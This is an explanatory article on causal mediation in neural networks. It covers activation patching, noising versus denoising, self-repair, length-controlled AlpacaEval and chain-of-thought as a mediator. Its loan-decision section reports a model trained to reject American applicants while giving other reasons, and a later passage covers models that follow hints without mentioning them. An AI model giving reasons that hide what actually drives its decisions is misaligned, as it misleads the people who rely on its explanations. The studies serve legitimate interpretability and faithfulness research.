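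The choice of replacement involves a trade-off. A fixed replacement such as zero finds every component with any influence on the answer, including irrelevant ones. For example, removing a neuron that detects the word "dog" may make "is" less likely after "dog", although the neuron has no general role in grammar. The paired prompt finds fewer components, but those respond to the contrast the researcher chose. For a direct effect, the paired prompt is the better default because it answers a clear question, which is how much of the edit's effect would remain if this component behaved as it did before the edit.

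Studies use the word "resample" for different replacements. In Mueller and colleagues' survey, the replacement is an activation from a randomly sampled input. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, it is the activation from the paired input. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies a transformer that finds equations to fit data, it is the average activation over several altered versions of the same equation, and the paper has a separate term for using a single altered version. Depending on the definition, the direct effect is interventional, natural or controlled at a value specific to each prompt.

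### Practice in 2026

In their survey, Mueller and colleagues organise the field by the kind of mediator that researchers choose. Whole layers are few and quick to test but hard to interpret. Neurons and attention heads are more specific, but there are many of them, and a single neuron often has no clear meaning. More recent work uses directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of neurons. These are often easier to interpret, but researchers must first find them with additional training, and they may not be faithful to the original network. Testing every component separately takes a number of runs proportional to the number of components. Gradient-based approximations need only a fixed number of runs but are less accurate.

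The survey treats the indirect effect as the standard measure, since most studies aim to identify which components carry a behaviour. In a typical study of networks that process both images and text, *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) find that very few heads carry the effect for naming an object or for locating it, and that the most important heads for the two tasks are largely different. To make sure the networks relied on the object and not on its surroundings, they digitally removed it from each image and kept only the cases in which the network then stopped reporting it. Like Vig and colleagues' filter, this limits the findings to cases with a clear total effect.

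Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, show a network two sample images that share a pattern, such as small-large-small, and ask which of two further images belongs with them. One repeats the pattern with new objects, and the other repeats the objects without the pattern. In each network they find one dominant head for the pattern and one for the objects, and patching either head changes the logit difference between the two answers by about one unit.

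The direct effect is more useful for repairing a behaviour than for locating it. If a head carries part of a bias, the natural direct effect is the bias that would remain if an engineer made the head behave as it does on the unbiased version of the input. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) use the decomposition for repair in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*. They change a sensitive attribute in a patient's or customer's record, calculate total, natural direct and natural indirect effects layer by layer in a transformer for tabular data, and then adjust activations to reduce the bias. The patch has to leave out part of what a layer passes on, since otherwise the direct effect is zero by construction.

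### Direct effects of input features

The mediator can also be another input. A network that predicts body mass index might use the number of dogs a person owns and the distance they run each week. Owning a dog may make people run more, so distance can mediate the effect of dogs on body mass index. In *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2022) define controlled direct, natural direct and total effects of an input feature on a network's prediction. They train networks so that these effects match what experts know, for example that owning dogs has no direct effect on body mass index.

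The controlled direct effect is easy to compute, because the researcher changes one input and holds the others fixed. The natural direct effect and the total effect also depend on how far a given person would run with and without a dog. The network's weights don't contain that information, so the researcher needs a causal model of the people.

Anderson and colleagues face the same problem when they construct the edited record. They make one version by changing only the sensitive attribute, and another in which a language model also changes any features it predicts the attribute would affect. The first version measures the attribute's direct effect on the prediction, with the rest of the record held fixed, and the second approximates its total effect. That approximation is only as good as the language model's causal assumptions, which patching the network cannot check.

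## Why direct and indirect effects in a network may not add up

In a network, as in a table, the total effect is the sum of the natural direct effect, the pure indirect effect and the mediated interaction. If we code the corrupted prompt as 0 and the clean prompt as 1, subtracting the first two from the total effect leaves

mediated interaction = Y(1) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0),

which uses the scores from all four runs. For the invented attention head in the nurse prompt, the parts are 3.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which sum to 4.6. The direct and indirect effects add up on their own only if the interaction is zero, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that in transformers it often isn't.

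Noising and denoising also give different results because of the interaction. Noising patches the clean run and measures the pure indirect effect plus the interaction, while denoising patches the corrupted run and measures only the pure indirect effect.

The two can differ completely. Suppose heads A and B are both active on the clean prompt and inactive on the corrupted one. In one circuit the score is 1 only if both heads are active, and in another it is 1 if at least one is.

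| Effect with head A as the mediator | Both heads needed | Either head enough |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 1 | 1 |
| Total indirect effect (noising) | 1 | 0 |
| Pure indirect effect (denoising) | 0 | 1 |
| Natural direct effect | 0 | 1 |
| Mediated interaction | +1 | −1 |

Noising misses head A when B is enough without it, and denoising misses A when A is useless without B. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the rule for larger circuits. Noising finds every component of a serial circuit, in which each step needs the one before, but only the last component of a circuit with parallel alternatives. Denoising finds every component of the parallel circuit but only the last component of the serial one.

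### Every component has a bypass

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing it. This is called a skip connection, and it means information can always get past a component. Information can bypass an attention head through the stream as it enters the layer and through the outputs of the other heads in that layer.

Let h be the component's output and r the contribution of its bypass. The later layers receive only the sum r + h and compute the score Ψ(r + h) from it. The four runs evaluate Ψ for each combination of clean and corrupted values of h and r. The total indirect effect is the change in Ψ when h moves from h₀ to h₁ with the bypass at r₁. The pure indirect effect is the change for the same move with the bypass at r₀. The two changes would be equal if Ψ were linear, but attention, MLPs and normalization are nonlinear, so the effect of moving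 h can depend on r.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

mediated interaction = (h₁ − h₀)ᵀ H̄ (r₁ − r₀),

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four points. It follows that

|mediated interaction| ≤ ‖h₁ − h₀‖ × ‖r₁ − r₀‖ × C,

where C is the largest curvature of Ψ anywhere in the parallelogram. The interaction is thus at most the distance the component moves, times the distance its bypass moves, times how sharply the rest of the network bends between them.

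As a check, let z be a single number instead of a list, and let Ψ(z) = z²/2, so the second derivative is 1 everywhere. If the component changes z by 0.5 and the bypass changes it by 2, the interaction is 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1. Halving both changes cuts the interaction to 0.25. In general, halving a small change in the activations roughly halves the direct and indirect effects but divides the interaction by about four, so the interaction matters little when the two prompts produce nearly identical activations.

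This is why the direct and indirect effects nearly added up when Vig and colleagues changed only "she" to "he". Their result depends as much on those prompts as on GPT-2.

The interaction is also zero if the effects of moving h and r add, even if each effect is nonlinear. This happens in most networks built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a hand-written program into transformer weights and stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 such programs from a benchmark for interpretability methods and found no interaction in 99 of them. The benchmark therefore barely tests whether a method can handle interactions.

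### The indirect-object task in GPT-2

Consider the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small does this to a circuit of 26 of its 144 attention heads:

- Name movers copy the right name to the output, and negative name movers push against it.
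- Backup name movers contribute more when the researcher removes the name movers.
- Several kinds of earlier heads detect which name occurs twice.
- S-inhibition heads use that information to steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only by removing whole groups of heads, which few researchers do now. The circuit is therefore a good test of single-component patching.

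Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts. In each pair, the corrupted prompt has the same template but three unrelated names, so no name repeats. The table gives average effects in logits for six of the heads, where L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect | Mediated interaction | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
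| L9H6 | name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| L5H5 | detects repetition | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| L3H0 | detects repetition | +0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest pure indirect effect of any head, but removing it from a clean run lowers the output by only 0.3 logits. With L9H9 as the mediator, the natural direct effect is the total effect minus 0.294, and the total direct effect is the total effect minus 2.575. An analyst who reports only the natural direct effect would conclude that nearly all of the effect of changing the names bypasses L9H9.

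The estimated effect of L9H6 even changes sign. The head ranks second of 144 under denoising but 142nd under noising, where it appears to hurt the answer. The heads that detect repetition show the opposite pattern. Inserting their clean output into a corrupted run does almost nothing, because the heads they work with are still corrupted.

Each ranking therefore misses part of the circuit. The top 26 heads by noising include all nine that detect repetition, but noising puts the four backups that most resemble name movers at ranks 15–128. Denoising puts those four at ranks 4–12, but its top 26 include only one of the nine, L5H5.

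These figures are averages over prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across prompts is larger than its average, so the averages are a poor guide to what a head does on any one prompt.

### How often the two rankings disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ranked the heads by both effects in other tasks and networks. A rank correlation of 1 means that noising and denoising rank the heads in the same order.

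| Task | Change from clean to corrupted prompt | Network | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | singular or plural noun | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | one word | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | last digits of the first year become 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | three new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
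| Indirect object | three new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year | last digits of the first year become 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

They attribute the pattern to how similar the prompts are in meaning. That fits the two versions of the indirect-object task, but a reader can't judge similarity from the text alone. Changing one noun leaves the rankings almost identical, while changing two digits leaves them only loosely related. The bound depends on how far the activations move, and we have to measure that distance.

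The low correlations probably overstate the practical disagreement, because they count every head equally. On the indirect-object task with new names, the heads ranked 19th to 133rd by pure indirect effect all have effects between +0.020 and −0.021 logits, so their order means very little. The fall of L9H9 from first to twelfth and of L9H6 from second to 142nd is stronger evidence of disagreement.

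### Patching several components at once

Researchers usually patch components one at a time and then use the scores to assemble a circuit. Effects of single components need not predict the effect of patching a group, because the components also interact with one another. For two components A and B, noising both gives

joint effect = total indirect effect of A + total indirect effect of B + cross-interaction.

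The cross-interaction is how much A's effect changes once the researcher has patched B. A larger group has one such term for every pair, triple and larger subset, or about 67 million for the circuit's 26 heads.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the cross-interaction between the 26 heads and the other 118 by replacing the outputs of each set with those from the corrupted prompt:

| Heads replaced | Fall in the score |
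|---|---|
| 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| all 144 heads | 3.68 |

Replacing all the heads does less damage than replacing the circuit alone, and did so for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other 118 heads raise the score by 1.44 logits when the circuit is intact but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is replaced, so the cross-interaction is −2.52 logits. A common test of a circuit measures how much performance survives when the researcher replaces everything outside it. In that test, the outside heads contribute 1.44 logits, but only because the circuit is intact.

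In the year task, the interaction is in the opposite direction. Removing the MLP in layer 1 lowers the score by 0.374 and removing the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517, but removing both lowers it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of 0.891. Each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other, so removing them one at a time understates their combined effect.

### Self-repair

When removing a component barely changes the output, later components often contribute more than they did before. Researchers call this self-repair. They usually measure it by subtracting the actual fall in the logit from the component's direct contribution to the logit. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

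Part of this is an artefact of removing something from the residual stream. The network divides the final stream by a scaling factor s that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the factor falls to some s′ and every remaining contribution grows. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* derives the resulting change in the logit when no later component responds:

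change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) × logit + (s/s′) × (change in the head's contribution)

If the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and s/s′ is 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2 per cent change in scale seems to have repaired more than half of the loss. The study attributes perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair to this rescaling. The amount depends on what replaces the head's output. For the head that the study examined most closely, rescaling amplified the other contributions on 100 per cent of tokens when the replacement was zero, but on 91 per cent when it was an activation from random text.

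The rest of the compensation comes from components that do respond. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched for them in GPT-2 small by measuring how much removing each head changes the output, first with the three name movers in place and again with them removed. Heads whose effect grows are candidate backups. Removing the name movers lowered the score only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The method ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that examines only the intact network.

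Two of the controls are persuasive. Removing the name movers while freezing the backups at their earlier outputs lowered the score by a further 0.57 logits, so the backups' response does help preserve the answer. With the scaling factors kept fixed, the method found the backups even more reliably, so rescaling did not create the signal. The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Growth in a head's effect correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

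It is a separate question whether these heads were waiting in reserve. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they were already acting, but in the opposite direction. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found in each model one or two neurons that carry more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of deleting these core neurons, they varied their signal by a dose λ. At +1 a core neuron has its normal activation, at −1 it has the activation from the opposite statement, and at 0 it is halfway between. They then measured the contribution of later units and fitted a line:

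contribution = own + γλ

For neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B, on true statements, own is −0.33 and γ is −0.73. The neuron therefore contributes −1.06 in the normal network, −0.33 when the core signal is deleted, and +0.40 when it is reversed. Deleting the core signal raises the contribution by 0.73, which might look like a backup switching on. On Ahmad and colleagues' account, a constant opposing force has become weaker. Of the 81 later units that the core neurons could reach, 52 had reliably negative slopes and 16 had positive ones.

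The line is only an approximation. It predicted held-out doses fairly well, but a curve through the same three points predicted them better, and the line fails outside the range from −1 to +1. The main experiment covers only one task. However, the results on GPT-2 small agree with those of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who used different prompts and a different patch. In both studies, when the name movers lose their signal, the negative name mover L10H7 responds strongly, the backups L11H2 and L10H2 respond moderately, and the supposed backups L10H1 and L10H10 hardly respond.

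Ahmad and colleagues also point out that zero, average and random replacements each give a dose that varies from prompt to prompt and that the researcher doesn't choose. Replacing L9H6's activation with its average put it outside the head's normal range for 40 per cent of prompt pairs. Studies that use different replacements can therefore report different amounts of self-repair for the same head.

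Self-repair can occur without mediated interaction. Suppose that a head adds 1 to the score, and a later head always subtracts 0.6 times the first head's output. Removing the first head lowers the score by only 0.4, so self-repair is 0.6. But noising and denoising both give 0.4, so the interaction is zero. A counterweight with the same slope under both prompts makes a head less important than its direct contribution suggests, but it cannot explain the interaction of −2.281 for L9H9. That requires a different mechanism, such as a counterweight that acts only when the prompt contains a repeated name, or a backup that is enough by itself.

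Compensation also occurs without deletion, and it may fade as networks grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split it exactly into weaker opposition, stronger support from other components, and rescaling. When they removed ten heads that retrieve the name in GPT-2 XL, the three parts were 0.32, 0.51 and about 0.14 logits. In Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, they instead rounded the weights of ten such heads to 4 bits. The heads' contribution fell by 1.70 logits but the score fell by only 0.54. (They calibrated the rounding badly on purpose, so ordinary compression would do less damage.)

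They then compared Pythia models that had each lost 0.5 logits from their name-retrieving heads. The 410-million-parameter model recovered the full 0.5, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost 0.38. One reason is that opposing heads subtract about 25 per cent of the normal score in the small model but only 5 per cent in the large one, so the large model has less to regain when those heads subtract less. Much of what researchers know about self-repair comes from GPT-2 small, so it may not apply to current models.

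### Removing the interaction or reporting it

One way to avoid the interaction is to rank components by denoising, but as in the GPT-2 circuit, this misses heads that work only in combination. Another is to choose prompts so similar that the interaction is negligible, but the interaction can be small because the experiment didn't test the mechanism. For example, if the corrupted prompt swaps the two names, a name still repeats, and the heads that detect repetition still detect it. With these prompts, none of the four induction heads, which help detect repetition, ranks in the top 26 under noising. When the corrupted prompt has three new names instead, one of these heads ranks second.

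A third way is to stop other components from compensating. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, borrow an example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so Suzy's throw seems to make no difference. Her throw does make a difference if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits. They apply this idea to a network by pinning some later components at their clean values while patching others, and averaging over many choices of which to pin. In GPT-2 small, ordinary noising gives the backups 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. Pinning gives the backups 0.60 and the name movers 1.16.

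This matches most people's idea of which heads matter, but the pinned score describes a network whose backups can't respond, as they can in the real one. Pinning did not reliably produce better circuits. The paper's search method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets of heads do the most damage together. In GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, it did worse on all three measures of circuit quality when it pinned every eligible component. In Qwen3-1.7B, pinning found circuits that were more specific to the task but less complete.

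Over 15 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner with one setting per model scored only slightly higher than ordinary noising of single heads on the damage done by removing the circuit (0.65 against 0.64). Both scored 0.59 on the performance that the circuit preserves. Choosing settings separately for each task raised JuntaLearner's scores to 0.67 and 0.61, but picking the best of many runs inflates scores. The clearest gain was in speed on the largest model, where training took about 15 minutes and exact testing of every head took 97 minutes.

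In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend keeping and reporting the interaction. This takes little extra compute, since the reverse patch adds one run per component for each prompt pair, or 144 runs per pair for the heads of GPT-2 small. It also avoids having to decide which of the two indirect effects is the real one. An engineer who wants to know what happens if a head fails in a working network needs the total indirect effect, which includes the interaction, while a researcher who wants to know what the head can do by itself needs the pure indirect effect.

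The interaction is less informative as an explanation. A negative value does not necessarily mean that a head compensates for missing name movers. Three of the four backups that resemble name movers have negative interactions, but their effects are about the same whether or not the name movers are present. Positive values occur both for heads that detect repetition and for negative name movers, although these two groups have opposite relationships with the S-inhibition heads. The interaction shows that a head's effect depends on the rest of the network, but finding out which part requires further patching.

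### Checking a published patching result

A reader can test most patching results with a few questions:

- Did the researchers use noising or denoising? Noising leads to the natural direct effect and denoising to the total direct effect. A gap between the two is the interaction, not measurement error.
- Does the corrupted prompt switch off the mechanism? If it leaves the relevant feature in place, as swapping two names does, a component can look unimportant because nothing about its job changed.
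- What replaced the activation? Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons in a small Qwen3 model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, and 12 random neurons did nothing. But giving the neurons their values from other capital questions also did nothing. They supplied a nearly constant signal that the answer needed, with no sign that it concerned the particular city.
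- Do the separate effects add up to the joint effect? If not, the components interact, and a ranking of single scores is a poor guide to the group. Additivity isn't proof of a good explanation either, since the effects of Yavuz's 12 neurons added up almost perfectly.
- Could other components have done the same? Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons on two-step questions in three models. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough.
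- If the study reports a backup, did the researchers freeze it and see the score fall further? Did they separate its response from rescaling?
- Are the scores exact? *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) points out that a popular gradient method, EAP-IG, moves all components from clean to corrupted together, so its score for one component includes interactions with the others. It should not replace an exact patch of the few components on which the conclusion depends.

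## Comparing language models with length or written reasoning held fixed

Anyone can observe some mediators in a language model's text, such as the length of an answer or the reasoning written before it. A researcher who runs the model can also edit that reasoning. The groups being compared are two models, two prompts or two kinds of user.

Suppose that two models, X and Y, answer the same prompts, and a judge compares each answer with a baseline model's answer. The invented results are:

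| | Model X (group 0) | Model Y (group 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of long answers | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| Win rate of short answers | 0.40 | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| Win rate of long answers | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| Overall win rate | 0.56 | 0.51 | −0.05 |

X leads by 5 points overall, although Y wins more often at each length. With X's lengths, Y would score 0.20 × 0.45 + 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.61, so the natural direct effect of switching from X to Y is 0.61 − 0.56 = +0.05. With Y's lengths, X would score 0.46, so the total direct effect is also +0.05.

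This calculation assumes that nothing else influences both the length of an answer and its chance of winning. Prompts do, but both models answer the same ones, so an analyst can compare them prompt by prompt. A harder problem is that a model may write more when it has more to say. If Y writes long answers only when it knows the subject well, making it write long answers to every prompt would produce padding, and the figure of 0.61 would be too high.

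### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark for chat models that uses a language model as the judge. The judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and the model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. The judge tends to prefer long answers, so developers could raise a model's score by making its answers longer.

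Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if a model's answers were as long as the baseline's. For each model m and baseline b they fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds of winning = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ

The first term is the model's general strength relative to the baseline. In the second, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of d, and φ is how much the judge rewards extra length. The tanh function flattens, so each further increase in length counts for less. The third term accounts for the difficulty of instruction x. The length-controlled win rate is the average over instructions of the probabilities predicted with d set to zero, which removes the second term.

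For example, suppose the first term is −0.4, φ is 0.8 and the third term is zero. If an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the log-odds are −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.21, which gives a 55 per cent chance of winning. At equal length, the log-odds are −0.4, which gives a 40 per cent chance.

Dubois and colleagues describe their target as a controlled direct effect, which is correct if the mediator is the difference in length, which they set to zero for every instruction. We can also treat the baseline as group 0 and the length of the answer as the mediator. M(0) is then the length of the baseline's own answer, and a model's length-controlled win rate minus 50 per cent is its natural direct effect compared with the baseline. For two other models, the difference between their length-controlled win rates is only a controlled direct effect at the baseline's lengths, which may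 be unusual for both.

One of their tests lets us split a total effect. They asked GPT-4 Turbo itself to be concise, or to give as much detail as possible, and compared the results with its ordinary answers. In percentage points, the effects are:

| Added instruction | Total effect | Natural direct effect | Total indirect effect, through length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | −27.1 | −8.1 | −19.0 |
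| Give as much detail as possible | +14.3 | +1.6 | +12.7 |

Most of the effect of both instructions therefore comes from the change in length. The remaining 8.1 points for conciseness could be a real effect, since a shorter answer leaves things out, or the regression may not have fully removed the influence of length.

Fixing length also reversed rankings on the real leaderboard of March 2024:

| Model | Average length relative to baseline | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
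|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 56% | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Snorkel's Mistral model | 128% | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |

Claude 3 Opus went from 5.9 points behind Snorkel's model to 10.4 points ahead. Proprietary models generally gained and open models lost, which fits the suspicion that developers of open models had tuned them to the judge's bias toward longer answers.

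Dubois and colleagues also compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Length control raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, but the p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so the evidence is only suggestive. Human voters may also prefer longer answers, so agreement with them doesn't show that length no longer affects the rankings.

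The method is vulnerable when quality determines length. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for good answers that were already about as long as the baseline's. Only good answers then had a length difference near zero, so the regression estimated high quality at equal length. The altered model's ordinary win rate was 3.7 per cent, but its length-controlled rate was 25.9 per cent. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2 per cent, still more than three times the ordinary rate.

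*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that ordinary instructions can also change the score. When only the requested length changed, a Llama-3 model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23 and 29 per cent. A difference of a few points between two models could therefore come from differences in their prompts.

A simpler alternative, the length-balanced win rate, averages a model's win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with its win rate on shorter ones. If the two win rates are weighted equally, the difference between two models' averages is an interventional direct effect. In the example above, X would score 0.50 and Y 0.55. Dubois and colleagues found the length-balanced win rate much easier to manipulate than their own method: the truncation trick raised it by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for theirs. It also suffers from thin overlap when a model almost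 always writes more than the baseline, because there are few shorter answers to average.

### Written reasoning as the mediator

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought or trace, before they answer. The model generates its answer from both the prompt and the trace, so a change in the prompt can affect the answer directly or by changing the trace.

To measure the natural direct effect, a researcher lets the model write a trace under the original prompt, changes the prompt, puts the old trace after it, and records the answer. This is activation patching with text in place of an activation. The model usually picks its words at random, so the researcher repeats the procedure with many traces and averages the results:

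E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₘ P(answer | prompt 1, trace m) × P(trace m | prompt 0)

This is the mediation formula with traces as the mediator values. For a given pair of prompts, the cross-world condition holds by construction, because the random choices that produced the trace are separate from those that produce the answer, so the natural and interventional direct effects are equal.

*Do models say what they learn?*, a write-up of preliminary research from 2025, applies this procedure to loan decisions. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, to approve every Canadian applicant and reject every American one. The trained model followed this rule in about 99.5 per cent of new cases but never gave nationality as a reason. It described a deficit of 1,090 dollars as a minor concern for a Canadian and as a sign of high risk for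 an otherwise identical American.

The researchers then took 1,200 cases in which the trace didn't mention nationality, changed the nationality in the prompt, and kept the trace. About 85 per cent of the recommendations stayed the same. They concluded that nationality affects the recommendations mostly through the trace, with a smaller direct effect.

That conclusion is reasonable for this experiment, but the remaining 15 per cent is a flip rate, not a natural direct effect on the approval rate. There are two differences:

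- A flip rate counts changes in either direction, while a natural direct effect subtracts changes towards rejection from changes towards approval.
- The experiment pooled American traces under Canadian prompts with Canadian traces under American prompts. If Americans are group 0, the first combination gives the natural direct effect and the second the total direct effect. With equal numbers of each, flips in 30 per cent of the first and none of the second would also give 15 per cent overall.

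The choice of cases also matters. About 44 per cent of the trained model's responses mentioned nationality. The experiment sensibly excluded these because a trace about an American would contradict a prompt about a Canadian, so the result applies only to the remaining responses. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured the effect of a different filter, which keeps only the questions that a model answers correctly. They edited a step in the reasoning on arithmetic tasks and checked whether the answer changed as it should. With GLM-5.3, the filter raised the measured rate of correct changes by 7.4 percentage points. They show that the difference between the filtered and unfiltered rates always equals the covariance between answering correctly and responding to the edit, divided by the share of correct answers.

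Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The model gets all of the easy ones right and responds to the edit in 90 per cent of them. It gets half of the hard ones right and responds to the edit in 50 per cent of them, whether or not its original answer was right. The response rate is 70 per cent over all tasks but 77 per cent over the correctly answered ones, because the filter removes half of the hard tasks and none of the easy ones.

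### Traces that already contain the conclusion

Readers of the loan study objected that a full trace leaves the model little to decide. If the trace ends by saying that the applicant will probably repay the loan on time, a recommendation to approve almost follows. One reader had found no direct effect in small experiments of this kind and suggested using smaller parts of the trace as mediators. Holding the full trace fixed resembles patching a whole layer of a network at every token, which makes the direct effect zero by construction.

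*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) shows that the final sentence of a reasoning trace can strongly affect a model's answer. On 60 problems whose traces had no explicit final answer, the model answered 10 correctly. With the reasoning steps unchanged, adding a sentence that stated the correct answer raised this to 34, and adding one that stated a wrong answer led the model to give that wrong answer on 37 problems. When researchers freeze a trace that ends with such a sentence, they may mostly be measuring whether the model copies the stated answer.

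The loan study's author tested the objection by freezing less of the trace. The last row of the table follows from the model's accuracy.

| What stays fixed | Recommendations that flip with nationality |
|---|---|
| the whole trace, and the model must answer at once | 15% |
| the whole trace, but the model may add to it | 25% |
| the first half of the trace | about 63% |
| nothing | about 99% |

These percentages are consistent with one another because each row has a different mediator. Any effect through text the model writes after the fixed part counts towards the direct effect, so with half the trace fixed, nationality can still act through the second half. Researchers who report "the direct effect of nationality" therefore also need to state how much of the trace was fixed and whether the model could continue it.

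One reader argued that the trained model had already decided based on the nationality, wrote the trace as an excuse, and then used it as a record of the decision. If so, longer or more varied training would teach the model to rely on the word in the prompt, and the direct effect would grow. The author agreed that the trace was a record but replied that the aim was to see what the model learns without the pressure of such training. Nobody in the discussion tested the prediction about longer training.

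Results on other tasks make this reading plausible. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), removing the reasoning trace changed at most 20 per cent of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Yet on one task, spotting anachronisms, replacing the trace with an incorrect one changed more than half of every model's answers. The models didn't need their reasoning on this task, but they followed incorrect reasoning when given it.

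The natural and controlled direct effects of changing a prompt can be very different. Suppose a model can answer from the prompt alone but follows any trace it sees. Changing the prompt while keeping the trace from the original prompt gives a natural direct effect of zero. Removing the trace under both prompts gives a controlled direct effect equal to the total effect. A small natural direct effect therefore shows that the trace can override the prompt, but not that the model needed the trace to reach its answer.

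### Experiments that edit the reasoning

Most experiments on written reasoning hold the prompt fixed and change the reasoning, so they measure the effect of the mediator rather than a direct effect. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial snippets into the reasoning of three models across 45,000 samples, which reliably changed the answers.

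Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested models on tasks in which the intermediate text fully determines the correct decision. In one, a model fills in a true-or-false rubric for a chemistry answer and adds up the score, so flipping a rubric entry should change the score by a known amount. The researchers measured how often a model's decision matched its own rubric, and how often it matched the rubric both before and after an edit. Averaged over 12 models, the second rate was 18 to 23 percentage points lower on three of four benchmarks.

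The largest drop was on a task where models predict the output of a short program. Qwen3-235B's answers matched its own trace in 74 per cent of cases, but matched both the original and the edited trace in only 16 per cent. The program remains in the prompt, so a capable model has a strong direct route to the result and can disregard the edited trace. In the loan task, the trace usually determined the answer.

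Somov and colleagues relate their design to Pearl's front-door criterion, a method for estimating a causal effect through a mediator. The criterion doesn't fit well because it requires the whole effect to pass through the mediator, and their models read the input as well as the rubric. Their experiment doesn't depend on the criterion, since they edit the mediator themselves.

*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) defines a "bypass" score as 1 minus a mediation score. It measures mediation by patching the network's activations at the tokens of the reasoning trace and comparing the result with controls. If patching has no more effect than the controls, the bypass score is 1. The bypass score equals the natural direct effect's share of the total effect only if the mediation score equals the total indirect effect's share. Otherwise, the bypass score may also include interaction or an effect that the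 patch missed.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) moved traces between prompts. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions, they chose a trace that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then put the first sentence of this trace after the question without the hint, then the first two, and so on, and sampled 100 answers at each point. The share of hinted answers rose gradually with the number of sentences, usually without a jump at any one sentence.

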